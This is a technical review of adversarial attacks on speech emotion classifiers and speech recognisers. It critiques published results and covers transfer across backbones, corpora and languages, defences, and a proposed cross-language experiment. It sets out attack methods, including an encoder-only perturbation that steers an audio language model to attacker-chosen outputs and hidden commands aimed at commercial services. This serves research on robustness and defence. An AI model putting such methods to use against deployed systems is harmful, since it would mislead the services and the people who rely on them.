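"Success" in the table must be the share of all test recordings whose predicted label changed, which differs from the attack success rate defined earlier. On IEMOCAP, Emo18 labelled 590 of the 1,151 test recordings correctly before the attack. Its 71.16% success rate under STAA-Net corresponds to 819 of the 1,151, but to no whole number out of 590. Attacks that changed one value scored 0%, so a recording doesn't count as a success just because it was already mislabelled. A recording whose label changed from wrong to right does count, which matters on IEMOCAP because Emo18 got almost half the labels wrong before the attack.

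A high rate may also mean that the classifier gave nearly every attacked recording the same label. If its original labels were spread roughly like the true ones, this would change 82% to 89% of labels on DEMoS and 72% to 79% on the IEMOCAP test set, depending on the label. Several of STAA-Net's results on the two small networks are close to these ranges, including 82.4% for Zhao19 on DEMoS and 79.2% on IEMOCAP. In these cases, the perturbation may have drowned out the speech. Chang and colleagues report neither the labels given to the attacked recordings nor a control with random noise, so it is hard to know how much of the transfer comes from a weakness the networks share. The same doubt applies to the 2017 transfer from WaveCNN to WaveRNN.

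As a check, they also trained the generator on Emo18 without the magnitude term, and it produced only zeros for the test set. A perturbation of zero can't change a label, yet they report success rates of 12.9% on Emo18, 12.8% on Zhao19, 2.4% on wav2vec 2.0 and 1.6% on WavLM. Either a few values weren't zero, or something else in the evaluation changes labels. Until someone finds the cause, gaps of around ten points on the small networks deserve little weight.

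The same version of the generator changed 12.5% of the values on the validation set. A single trained generator seems unlikely to do that and then output only zeros on the test set, so Chang and colleagues probably trained separate generators for validation and testing. If so, the differences between the two sets of results include variation between training runs. Some of these differences are large. The transferred attack from Emo18 to Zhao19 on DEMoS succeeded on 85.0% of validation recordings and 53.6% of test recordings.

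The shares of changed values are also oddly round fractions. With Emo18 as the surrogate on DEMoS, they were 12.50% on the validation set and 6.25% on the test set, exactly one eighth and one sixteenth. With wav2vec 2.0 on the IEMOCAP validation set, the share was 3.12%, or about one in 32. Such round averages would be unlikely if the generator chose positions to suit each recording. I suspect it changed values at regular intervals, whatever the recording. The perturbation would then be closer to a fixed pattern than the design suggests. Plotting the changed positions for a few recordings would test this.

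Sparsity had no consistent effect on transfer either. When Chang and colleagues removed the sparsity term, the generator changed every value of the waveform. With Emo18 as the surrogate, the attack's success rate on WavLM fell from 28.4% to 7.8% on the DEMoS test set, but with wav2vec 2.0 it rose from 52.1% to 72.9%.

They describe perturbations at around 17 dB as imperceptible, citing earlier work that puts the threshold near 20 dB. But their signal-to-noise ratio compares peaks, so at 17.5 dB the largest change is more than an eighth of the speech's peak amplitude. They ran no listening test and acknowledge that human evaluation would give a fuller assessment. Changing only a few values doesn't make a perturbation hard to hear either, because an isolated change in a waveform is a click, with energy at every frequency.

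### Whether attacks transferred better on Italian or English

None of these experiments tested an attack trained on one language against the other. The 2020 generators were trained and tested only on DEMoS. Chang and colleagues trained separate STAA-Net generators for DEMoS and IEMOCAP and tested each on its own corpus. The abstract of the journal version names the same two corpora. These experiments therefore provide evidence only of transfer between models within a corpus.

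A first test across the two corpora would be fairly easy, because the code is public and the corpora share three labels (anger, happiness and sadness). One could run the DEMoS generator on the English recordings with those labels and count how many of the IEMOCAP classifiers' predictions change, using random noise of the same size as a control.

The published results allow a comparison of how well attacks transferred within each corpus. On the test sets, the six transferred STAA-Net attacks succeeded on an average of 56.0% of Italian recordings and 56.5% of English ones. On the validation sets, the averages were 67.5% for Italian and 37.3% for English. If language caused that gap, a similar one should appear on the test sets, which come from the same corpora.

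Perturbation strength explains the pattern better. A rough estimate of strength combines the share of values changed with the signal-to-noise ratio, assuming every changed value moved by the maximum amount. The table gives this estimate as power in decibels relative to the peak of the speech, so −22 is stronger than −30. The success rates are averages over the three networks other than the surrogate.

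| Data and surrogate | Italian success | English success | Italian perturbation | English perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, Emo18 | 57.7% | 40.0% | −25.9 dB | −29.1 dB |
| Validation, wav2vec 2.0 | 77.3% | 34.7% | −26.1 dB | −39.8 dB |
| Test, Emo18 | 41.1% | 58.9% | −29.6 dB | −22.0 dB |
| Test, wav2vec 2.0 | 70.9% | 54.0% | −26.1 dB | −33.1 dB |

In all four rows of the table, attacks transferred better on the corpus with the stronger perturbation. That is a small sample, and the signal-to-noise ratios are averages over successful attacks only. Still, the table shows that the choice of ε did little to make the attacks comparable. Chang and colleagues expected the smaller ε to weaken the attack on IEMOCAP, but the signal-to-noise ratios imply that the English test recordings were much quieter. With Emo18 as the surrogate, the perturbation on IEMOCAP was stronger relative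 to the speech.

Even with equal perturbations, the comparison could show little about the effect of language, because the corpora also differ in other ways. DEMoS, the Italian corpus, has seven labels and induced emotions, while IEMOCAP, the English one, has four labels and acted emotions. WavLM's clean test UAR was 92.4% on DEMoS and 66.9% on IEMOCAP. Chang and colleagues also cut three of the loss weights to a tenth when they trained the generator on Emo18 with English speech.

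### Related attacks since 2024

Besides STAA-Net, there is a generative attack on emotion classifiers by Wang and colleagues, described in the review *Generative Technology for Human Emotion Recognition* (2024). It uses a generative adversarial network and aims for a chosen emotion instead of any wrong one. More recent work on transfer has mostly concerned speech recognition, but two of its ideas could apply to emotion classifiers.

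The first is to aim at features that many networks are likely to share. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss term that steers perturbations towards low-level acoustic features taken from speech representation models. The paper reports that this significantly improved the transfer of existing attacks between three speech recognisers without reducing audio quality. Emotion classifiers also depend on low-level acoustic features, so the method might work on them, though the speech recognition results don't establish that.

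The second is to use several surrogates at once. The attack in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) alters speech to mislead surrogate encoders jointly, without access to the target's parameters or gradients. This resembles the joint training that Ren and colleagues compared with lifelong learning, where adding VGG-16 to CNN-4 lowered an unseen ResNet-50's UAR from 54.5% to 49.1%.

Later work on speech recognition also uses attack generators. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) describes one that is trained against a single recogniser and then attacks others without further training. The paper also swaps generators between two speech corpora, testing each on the corpus it wasn't trained on.

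## Emotion classifiers built on shared pre-trained speech models

Two of the four classifiers in the STAA-Net experiments were built on the pre-trained speech models wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. Much current research on speech emotion recognition starts from such models. *How Attention Shapes Emotion* (2026), for example, tests WavLM, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the multilingual XLSR on podcast speech. Teams that build classifiers for different languages may therefore start from the same published weights (the backbone). An attacker can download those weights too, and might be able to use them to attack every classifier built on that backbone.

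### How a backbone becomes an emotion classifier

Pre-training needs no emotion labels. Wav2vec 2.0 masks stretches of a recording and learns to pick out the true content of each stretch from among decoys. HuBERT sorts short frames of sound into clusters and learns to predict the cluster of each masked frame. WavLM's training also includes noisy and overlapping speech. The large versions of all three have 24 layers, each producing 1,024 numbers per frame.

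The least compute-intensive way to add emotion recognition is to freeze the backbone and train a small network, or head, on its output. *TrustSER* (Feng, Hebbar and Narayanan, 2023) takes a weighted average of all the layers, with weights learned for the task. Two small convolutional layers process each frame. The head then averages over time and passes the result to two final layers that predict the emotion. It uses every layer because, as *SISER* (2026) notes, different layers encode complementary acoustic information.

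Other teams retrain some or most of the backbone. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) froze the bottom 9 of 24 layers and updated the top 15. *Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation for Speech Enhancement and Robust Emotion Recognition* (Tzeng, Busso and Lee, 2025) updated all of WavLM's transformer layers and froze only the convolutional layers at the front. The more a team retrains, the less its classifier has in common with others built on the same backbone.

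### Why a shared backbone might carry an attack

If a German and an Italian classifier use the same frozen backbone, altering a recording changes the backbone's layer outputs identically in both. Whether both predicted labels change depends on the classifiers' heads.

Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, give a condition for a linear head. Let z(x) be the weighted average of the layer outputs for recording x. The label can't change as long as

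‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ < distance from z(x) to the nearest boundary between labels.

The left side is how far the perturbation δ moves the representation, and the right side is the head's margin. A large movement can change the label from any head on the backbone, but only if the representation crosses that head's boundary.

Direction therefore matters as well as distance. Suppose that a perturbation moves a 1,024-number representation by 10 units, and that the German and Italian heads each have a boundary 2 units away. If the movement points straight at the German boundary, the German label changes. If its direction is unrelated to the Italian boundary, it typically moves the representation only about 0.3 units (10/√1,024) towards or away from that boundary, and the Italian label stays the same. But the Italian label changes too if the representation moves at least 2 units, a fifth of the total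 movement, towards the Italian boundary. The directions to the two boundaries could plausibly be that similar when the heads are trained to recognise the same emotions, but this hypothesis needs testing on classifiers for different languages.

### Attacking the backbone alone

The closest test is in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (2021). Wu, Zheng and colleagues attacked wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT without using the task-specific heads or knowing the task. They averaged the layers' outputs with equal weights, since an attacker wouldn't know the learned weights, and used the basic iterative method (BIM) to push this average as far as possible from its original value. They then gave the altered recordings to heads for nine tasks, including four-emotion recognition on IEMOCAP.

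The table gives emotion accuracy, averaged over three random draws of 100 recordings.

| Perturbation | Wav2vec 2.0 classifier | HuBERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Made on the same backbone | 79.3% | 78.3% |
| Made on the other backbone | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Gaussian noise of similar strength | 95.7% | 99.0% |

Accuracy on this task is normally far below 100%, so Wu and colleagues presumably used only recordings that the classifiers already labelled correctly. If so, the drop in accuracy equals the attack success rate, which is about 21% when the attacker has the right backbone.

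The attacks also transferred between backbones. Over the three draws, perturbations made on HuBERT changed 38 of 300 labels from the wav2vec 2.0 classifier, while noise changed 13. Perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 changed 27 labels from the HuBERT classifier, while noise changed 3. Added noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the transfer.

However, moving the representation damaged some tasks more than others. The same method left the wav2vec 2.0 heads with 79.3% accuracy on emotion but only 55.7% on identifying the intent of a spoken command. In speech recognition, Gaussian noise moved the representation by 30% of its length and caused almost no errors, so a fairly large movement can be harmless if its direction doesn't help the attacker.

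The perturbations were faint but probably audible, although Wu and colleagues describe them as imperceptible. Five listeners tried to match a reference recording to either the original or the attacked version, and were right in 106 of 180 judgements (58.9%). If the judgements were independent, guessing would give a result that far from 50% only about 2% of the time.

The experiment supports half of the hypothesis, since an attack on the backbone alone can change emotion labels. It used only one emotion corpus, so it can't show whether the same altered recording causes errors in heads trained on different corpora. Researchers could test this directly with few resources. The German, Italian and English corpora in Facchinetti and colleagues' 2024 comparison have six emotions in common, so researchers could train a head for each language on those six emotions, using one frozen backbone. They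 could then alter a recording to attack the German classifier and test it on the Italian one. Repeating this with an Italian classifier on a different backbone would show how much of any transfer comes from sharing the backbone. Noise of equal strength would again be the control.

Attacks on audio language models, which give text answers to questions about sound, can work the same way. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) trained a single perturbation against the audio encoder of Qwen2-Audio, without access to the language model. They report that it worked across inputs and speakers and made the model produce outputs the attacker chose. They did not target emotion judgements, but a model that uses the same encoder to identify a speaker's mood may have the same weakness.

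In *SIGMA*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2026) present an attack on emotion classifiers that reuses only a mask. The mask marks which parts of the pre-trained features matter most, and the attack limits the perturbation to those parts. The paper reports that the mask, once computed, works across models and attack methods on two corpora, IEMOCAP and TESS. This doesn't establish that the perturbations themselves transfer, because the mask only determines where they are applied.

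### When fine-tuning changes the backbone

If a team retrains the whole backbone, the attacker no longer has its exact weights, but speech recognition research suggests that this may offer little protection. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (*TransferBreaker*, 2026) fine-tuned four public recognisers on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They used the public versions to compute perturbations at least 27 dB below the speech, then tested the altered recordings on the fine-tuned versions, which they had not queried beforehand.

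The table gives the word error rate, averaged over the four models. The rate can exceed 100% because words the recogniser wrongly inserts count as errors.

| Fine-tuned recogniser | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean speech | 10.1% | 14.8% | 24.3% |
| Ordinary, attacked | 81.3% | 91.8% | 104.6% |
| Standard adversarial training, attacked | 34.7% | 41.2% | 52.6% |
| TransferBreaker defence, attacked | 21.8% | 24.2% | 37.6% |

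The attack added between 71 and 80 points in every language. Nafez and colleagues report that it still worked after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. Each attack transferred from a base model to a model fine-tuned from it, within one language. They did not test transfer between languages, for example by computing a perturbation with a Polish model and trying it on an Arabic one.

Their defence, TransferBreaker, targets the alignment between the two models' gradients, one of the factors that determine transfer in the linear example at the start. Standard adversarial training tries to make the target model less sensitive to perturbations in every direction, while TransferBreaker concentrates on directions that work against the public model. It trains the target model on perturbations computed with the public model and on others computed with a mixture of both models' gradients. It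 also keeps the target model's internal representation of an attacked recording close to the public model's representation of the clean recording. With this defence, the average word error rate on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%.

The public speech recognisers already transcribed all three languages, so the attacker could maximise their transcription errors directly. By contrast, a pre-trained backbone such as wav2vec 2.0 has no emotion output to attack, so an attacker would have to shift its representation, as Wu and colleagues did, or train an emotion classifier on it and use that as a surrogate.

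Nafez and colleagues tested a similar surrogate attack on their defence, in which the attacker applies the whole TransferBreaker procedure to separate training data. On three models in Polish and Portuguese, the defended recognisers averaged a word error rate of 24% under attacks from the public model and 43% under attacks from the surrogate. Knowing the backbone and the training method therefore helped the attacker considerably, even without the target's weights or data. It is unknown whether this also holds for an emotion surrogate trained on another language.

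### Seven backbones and four emotion corpora

In TrustSER, Feng and colleagues compared seven frozen backbones on four English corpora, keeping four emotions in each. IEMOCAP and CREMA-D contain acted speech, MSP-Improv contains improvised scenes, and MSP-Podcast contains podcast recordings. The researchers ran FGSM separately on each classifier at a signal-to-noise ratio of 45 dB, which makes the perturbation's amplitude about 0.6% of the speech's. They attacked only test recordings that the classifier had labelled correctly.

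| Backbone | Parameters (millions) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| APC | 4.1 | 88.2% |
| Whisper Tiny | 8.2 | 78.9% |
| Whisper Base | 20.6 | 73.2% |
| TERA | 21.3 | 70.7% |
| Whisper Small | 88.2 | 61.0% |
| WavLM Base+ | 94.7 | 57.9% |
| Wav2vec 2.0 Base | 95.0 | 53.9% |

These are averages over the four corpora. The paper doesn't give results for each corpus, so readers can't tell whether acted speech was easier to attack than podcasts. The code in USC SAIL's *Trustworthy Speech Emotion Recognition* runs the attack on one corpus at a time, so anyone with the recordings could calculate the separate results.

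The attack success rate falls steadily as the number of parameters rises, and Feng and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. Whisper Tiny recognised emotions about as well as wav2vec 2.0 but was much easier to attack, so clean performance doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The choice of attack might explain it, because FGSM takes only a single step and may work less well on deeper networks. An attack with many steps could reduce or remove the larger models' advantage.

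Feng and colleagues also retrained the last layer of Whisper Tiny and found that this made the classifier easier to attack. They suggest that fine-tuning makes the pre-trained representation less general. This was a case study of one small backbone, so it is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning WavLM or wav2vec 2.0.

### Stronger attacks and a stabilised backbone

In October 2026, Mousavi and colleagues tested the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM on keyword spotting, intent classification, speaker identification and four-emotion recognition on IEMOCAP. They kept the pre-trained models frozen and added linear classifiers. The signal-to-noise ratio was 30 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude could be about 3% of the speech's, which is 5.6 times the TrustSER limit.

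Every recording was attacked in four ways. The first attack, AutoPGD, is an iterated gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, and it increased the classifier's loss. The second pushed the recording toward the nearest boundary between labels, and the third moved the weighted layer average as far as possible. The fourth shaped the perturbation to be harder to hear. Each attack ran for 50 steps from two starting points, and a recording counted as correct only if the classifier still labeled it correctly under all four attacks.

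| Backbone | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Stabilised, clean | Stabilised, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec 2.0 | 67.5% | 0.8% | 64.0% | 29.6% |
| HuBERT | 68.9% | 0.9% | 65.5% | 32.7% |
| WavLM | 71.2% | 1.3% | 67.7% | 34.0% |

The attacks succeeded on 98% to 99% of the recordings that the ordinary classifiers had labelled correctly. These backbones are larger than any in TrustSER, so size alone does not protect a classifier against a strong enough attack. The larger perturbation accounts for some of the difference, and the experiment does not show which backbone would be most robust at 45 dB.

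"Transferable" in the title of Mousavi and colleagues' paper refers to robustness, not to attacks. They aimed to make a backbone robust once, before its later uses were known, so that every classifier built on it would benefit. They used 100 hours of unlabelled speech. For each recording, they searched for the perturbation that changed the layers' outputs most, then updated the backbone to reduce that change. A second loss term kept the representation of clean speech close to the original.

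They stabilised all the layers because a future classifier may give weight to any of them. If no layer moves by more than a certain distance, no weighted average of the layers can either. For wav2vec 2.0, emotion accuracy under attack was 9.8% when they stabilised only the last layer and 26.5% when they stabilised every layer. They then trained each head on clean recordings and adjusted it to increase its margin, which raised this accuracy to 29.6%.

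The attacks still succeeded on about half of the emotion recordings that the stabilised classifiers had labelled correctly. Full adversarial training of wav2vec 2.0 for emotion gave higher accuracy under attack, at 38.7%, with a clean accuracy of 62.6%. But it took 10.7 GPU-hours per task, while stabilising the backbone took 18.9 GPU-hours once and then 0.37 for each task, so the shared defence takes less compute in total for two or more tasks. The paper does not test whether the benefit extends to emotion classifiers for other languages.

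The results for the separate attacks bear on the shared-backbone hypothesis. Even without targeting a boundary, the attack that only moved the representation still changed about 31% of the correct emotion labels on the stabilised wav2vec 2.0, compared with 50% for the attack that aimed at the nearest boundary. However, the representation attack used the layer weights learned for emotion, which Wu and colleagues' attacker didn't have.

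Reducing how far attacks move the representation was also not enough by itself. When Mousavi and colleagues dropped the term that preserved the clean representation, attacks moved the representation even less, but accuracy under attack, averaged over the four tasks, fell by 30 points. The backbone apparently became steadier partly by losing distinctions that the heads needed.

### Ordinary noise is a different test

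A classifier that is robust to background noise may still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Tzeng and colleagues trained emotion classifiers on clean podcast speech and tested them with babble, a mixture of other people's voices. They used macro F1, which accounts for missed recordings and false alarms for each emotion, then averages over the emotions. With babble 10 dB below the speech, WavLM scored 0.555, wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.502 and HuBERT scored 0.422.

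Babble at 10 dB has 100 times the power of a perturbation at 30 dB. WavLM still recognised many emotions through the babble, but the weaker, optimised perturbations reduced its accuracy to 1.3%. The two experiments used different corpora and measures, but this could hardly explain such a large gap, since a classifier with 1.3% accuracy would also have a macro F1 close to zero.

The backbones also rank differently under noise than under attack. With babble 5 dB louder than the speech, WavLM scored 0.287, about twice HuBERT's 0.136. Tzeng and colleagues suggest that WavLM benefits from the noisy and overlapping speech in its pre-training. Under Mousavi and colleagues' attacks, however, the ordinary versions of WavLM and HuBERT were almost equally vulnerable, and in TrustSER the attack succeeded slightly more often on WavLM than on wav2vec 2.0. Developers therefore can't assume that WavLM's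 better performance in noise makes it harder to attack.

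## Carrying an attack from one dataset to another

A search of arXiv found no experiment in which adversarial examples made with an emotion classifier for one corpus or language were tested on a classifier for another. Someone may have published one elsewhere, but the best-known studies don't include one. *Deep Architecture Enhancing Robustness to Noise, Adversarial Attacks, and Cross-corpus Setting* (2020) reports attacks on classifiers trained on IEMOCAP and, separately, how such classifiers perform on unaltered recordings from MSP-Improv, but it doesn't combine the two. *STAA-Net* uses a separate generator for each of its two corpora.

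Researchers have come closer in speaker verification and speech recognition.

### Speaker verification on two corpora

A speaker verification system decides whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. In *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) trained one system on NTIMIT and another on YOHO, both English corpora. They used the NTIMIT system to compute FGSM perturbations for NTIMIT recordings, rebuilt the audio with these perturbations, and gave it to the YOHO system. The YOHO system's accuracy fell from 81.55% on rebuilt recordings without a perturbation to 58.93% on attacked ones, and its rate of wrongly accepting impostors rose from 12% to 46%.

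The two systems used different features, Mel spectra for NTIMIT and MFCCs for YOHO. Kreuk and colleagues also transferred an attack between these two kinds of features within YOHO, which lowered accuracy from 81% to 62.25%. Comparing the two transfers gives a rough estimate of how much the change of corpus weakened the attack. Across corpora, the target lost 22.6 points of accuracy, 38% of the surrogate's 59.9-point loss. Within YOHO, the target lost 18.75 points, 39% of the surrogate's 48-point loss. Changing the corpus therefore seems to have hardly weakened the attack.

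That experiment tested only one pair of corpora in one direction, without a random-noise control. Speaker verification is also an easier case than emotion, because being the same person means the same thing in every corpus. The YOHO system was 81.55% accurate on NTIMIT recordings, only 6 points below its accuracy on its own corpus.

### A generator trained on one corpus and used on another

The most detailed test across datasets comes from speech recognition. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Jiani Xie and colleagues attack a speech recogniser while the person is still talking. Their generator takes the first one to four seconds of an utterance, the recogniser's transcript of those seconds, and a language model's prediction of the next words. It uses these to produce a perturbation for the next three seconds, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB.

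They trained some generators on LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook recordings, and others on the English part of Common Voice, which has about a hundred times as many speakers, more accents and cheaper microphones. They trained each generator for 28,500 steps, then tested it on both corpora against the same wav2vec 2.0 recogniser. The table shows the share of utterances whose word error rate rose by at least 10 percentage points and the share whose rate rose by at least 100.

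| Tested on | Seconds heard first | +10 points, trained on LibriSpeech | +10 points, trained on Common Voice | +100 points, trained on LibriSpeech | +100 points, trained on Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 1 | 76.5% | 61.2% | 14.6% | 9.4% |
| LibriSpeech | 2 | 77.0% | 66.5% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| LibriSpeech | 3 | 64.3% | 63.2% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| LibriSpeech | 4 | 60.6% | 52.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
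| Common Voice | 1 | 98.3% | 98.0% | 85.5% | 80.9% |
| Common Voice | 2 | 97.8% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| Common Voice | 3 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 74.3% | 79.7% |
| Common Voice | 4 | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.3% | 48.5% |

The attack also works on a different corpus. Generators trained on Common Voice raised the error rate on LibriSpeech far more than white noise at the same level, which changed it by no more than 0.2 points.

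Xie and colleagues also say that the two kinds of generator did equally well on LibriSpeech when given two or three seconds of audio first, agreeing within one percentage point at the 50-point and 100-point thresholds. Their table roughly supports this, though it shows a gap of 1.1 points at two seconds. But at the 10-point threshold, the generator trained on LibriSpeech led by 10.5 points after two seconds and by 15.3 after one. The mismatched generator caused about as many catastrophic failures but fewer moderate ones.

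On Common Voice, the order reverses with a four-second opening. The generator trained on LibriSpeech raised the error rate by 100 points or more on 76.3% of utterances, while the one trained on Common Voice did so on 48.5%. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because most Common Voice clips, which average 5.3 seconds, are too short to hold a four-second opening and a three-second attack. I doubt that clip length fully explains the result. About a third of their Common Voice test clips were long enough, and if the same share of the 250,000 training clips were, about 86,000 were usable, three times as many as LibriSpeech had in total.

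A bad training run could also explain the drop. The researchers appear to have trained one generator for each corpus and opening length, and their results are unstable elsewhere. With a one-second opening on LibriSpeech, the average error rate was 35.6% when the attack started immediately, 16.3% when it started half a second later and 18.9% when it started a full second later.

The numbers in the Common Voice rows are higher partly for reasons unrelated to the generators. Even before the attack, the recogniser had an error rate of 26% on Common Voice, compared with 2% on LibriSpeech. A three-second perturbation also covers more than half of an average Common Voice clip but only a quarter of a LibriSpeech one. It is therefore fairer to compare generators tested on the same recordings.

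For emotion classifiers, the larger limitation is that both corpora are in English and the attack targets the same recogniser throughout. A generator can learn that recogniser's weakness from one set of recordings and exploit it on another set, but the experiment doesn't test whether a recogniser trained on different speech has the same weakness.

### Changing the recogniser

Xie and colleagues changed the recogniser in a separate test, but only on LibriSpeech. Both recognisers had error rates of about 2% on clean speech. The best generator, trained against wav2vec 2.0, raised the error rate to 35.6% on that recogniser and 19.1% on HuBERT, which it hadn't been trained against. Averaged over all 12 timings, the transferred attack gave HuBERT an error rate of 11.3%. A single fixed perturbation reached 8.5%, so most of the transferred effect didn't depend on the individual utterance.

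The attack had almost no effect on Whisper: the average error rate was 4.4% with the attack and about 4% without it. Whisper differs from wav2vec 2.0 in its input, architecture and training data, so we can't tell from this result which difference protected it.

Attacks can also transfer in the other direction. The feature-vocoder attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* alters the WavLM features of the speech by up to 10% of their overall size, then rebuilds the sound. Whisper-small had an error rate of 75.4% on recordings altered to fool it. On the same recordings, a HuBERT recogniser had an error rate of 39.8% and a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser 42.1%. The altered speech was still intelligible to people, as ten volunteers transcribed it with an error rate of only 5.5%.

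This doesn't contradict the failure against Whisper, because the first attack can add only a set amount of noise to the waveform, while the second has no such limit. It may also help that WavLM's features resemble those inside HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Anyone who tries the feature-vocoder attack on emotion classifiers will need listeners to label the emotion in the rebuilt recordings again. A rebuilt recording can keep every word and still sound less angry, in which case the classifier's new label may be correct.

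### Several languages

The feature-vocoder attack also worked on Mandarin, with a character error rate of 72.3% on Whisper-small, but its developers had re-run it on a Mandarin surrogate model. Facchinetti and colleagues also re-ran their attacks for each language when they compared German, Italian and English.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, came closer to a single attack for many languages. Multilingual versions of Whisper detect the language of a recording before transcribing it. Olivier and Raj attacked the language detector, so that the model would transcribe Lithuanian, for example, as if it were Serbian. With a separate white-box perturbation for each recording, at 45 dB, the error rate rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which made up little of Whisper's training data. It could reach 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. English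 and Italian were less affected, with error rates rising by 16 to 60 points.

They then fitted one fixed perturbation, at 40 dB, to 70 sentences, ten from each of the seven languages. On new sentences, it raised the error rate by 20 to 40 points in every language. So one sound can disrupt one model's transcription of seven languages. But the perturbation had been fitted to all seven, and it exploited a language detector, which emotion classifiers don't normally have. Fitting the perturbation to six languages and testing it on the seventh would be a better test of transfer and would take little extra work.

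More recent work offers a little evidence about languages an attack was not trained on. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes a generator that hides a speaker's identity. It was trained on LibriSpeech, an English corpus, and then applied to AIShell, a Mandarin one. The paper reports that processing the altered recordings reduced the perturbations' effect on speaker identification in both languages, which implies that they had some effect in Mandarin. This may not apply to emotion classifiers, because voices may differ less between languages than emotional expression does. Nafez and colleagues (2026) attacked Polish, Portuguese and Arabic recognisers, but did not carry an attack from one language to another.

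### Why so many attacks fail to transfer

One survey of speech recognition found that transferred attacks "almost universally fail", but Chen and colleagues disputed this. Later results support both sides, depending on how loud the perturbation is and whether the attacker designed it to transfer.

The clearest failure to transfer involves networks that remove background noise from speech. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), perturbations shaped to be inaudible had almost no effect on any model except the one they were made for. They didn't even transfer between three versions of the same network, Demucs. A perturbation trained on two of the versions made the third's output slightly worse, but the speech was still intelligible.

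Jin and colleagues had more success with louder perturbations. They perturbed 200 LibriSpeech clips to fool the DeepSpeech recogniser, then tested the perturbed clips on two commercial services and Whisper. They counted an attack as successful if more than half of the characters in the transcript changed. The last three rows are for attacks that include their acoustic-feature loss term.

| Attack made on DeepSpeech | Signal-to-noise ratio | Alibaba | iFlytek | Whisper |
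|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAAG | 15.0 dB | 5.0% | 20.5% | 10.5% |
| C&W | 8.8 dB | 12.5% | 26.0% | 29.5% |
| Y&S | 7.6 dB | 22.0% | 36.5% | 38.5% |
| FAAG with acoustic features | 13.1 dB | 27.5% | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| C&W with acoustic features | 8.8 dB | 38.5% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Y&S with acoustic features | 8.1 dB | 40.5% | 64.5% | 60.0% |

The louder attacks transferred better without the extra term. Adding the term at least doubled C&W's success rate on all three systems while the noise level stayed practically the same, so loudness can't explain that gain.

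Noise alone doesn't seem to explain the errors either. Whisper's word error rate was 51% under plain C&W and 77% with the extra term. In Olivier and Raj's experiments, an earlier version of the large Whisper model had an error rate of only 33% under white noise as loud as the speech (0 dB). Still, every perturbation in the table would be easy to hear.

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, tried to make three commercial services recognize the command "turn off the light". Ordinary adversarial examples worked in 2, 1 and 2 of 20 cases. When the researchers randomly set half of the values to zero at each step, so that the perturbation couldn't depend on any small group of them, the attack worked in 13, 12 and 11 cases. An attacker with a single attempt would succeed less often with either method, because the researchers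 queried the services every ten steps and counted a success if any version worked.

A speech emotion experiment that used only an ordinary iterated attack could therefore find no transfer between German and Italian simply because the attack had overfitted the surrogate model. The experiment should also include at least one method designed to transfer, such as a generator, and test that method within one language first.

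### The same experiment for emotion

The corresponding experiment would train emotion classifiers for German, Italian and English, prepare an attack on each and test it on all three.

| Attack prepared on | German target | Italian target | English target |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | another German model | German to Italian | German to English |
| Italian | Italian to German | another Italian model | Italian to English |
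| English | English to German | English to Italian | another English model |
| Nothing (random noise) | control | control | control |

The diagonal cells use a second, separately trained model in the same language. If they used a direct attack on the target, the experiment could not separate the drop in attack success caused by changing the model from the drop caused by changing the language.

The three corpora in the 2024 comparison are enough to start with. All the classifiers should use the six emotions those corpora share. The test actors must not appear in the training data, so each round should hold out one woman and one man until every actor has been tested. These two steps remove some of the faults of the original comparison.

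The attacker should scale every perturbation to the same signal-to-noise ratio, measured on the waveform, and repeat the test at several ratios. The random noise should have the same power as the perturbation. A useful second control is the perturbation played backwards. Reversing it doesn't change its energy at each frequency, so this control would show whether the classifier is merely sensitive to those frequencies.

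Each language needs several models trained from different random seeds. With five per language, each transfer from one language to another can be tested on 25 pairs of surrogate and target models, enough to show whether a result depends on one unusual training run.

Even then, each language would have only one corpus, so a failed transfer from English to Italian might be due to the recording room rather than the language. Adding a second English corpus, such as CREMA-D, would help separate the two. If an attack prepared on RAVDESS transferred no better to CREMA-D than to the Italian corpus, there would be little reason to attribute the failure to language.

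### Poor accuracy before the attack

In every cell off the diagonal, one of the two classifiers has to process speech from a corpus it wasn't trained on. Emotion classifiers are bad at this, a problem that speaker verification largely avoids. Milner, Jalal and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Corpus Study on Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested whether training on acted emotions helps a classifier recognise natural ones, and concluded that the transfer of information "is not successful" without further adaptation.

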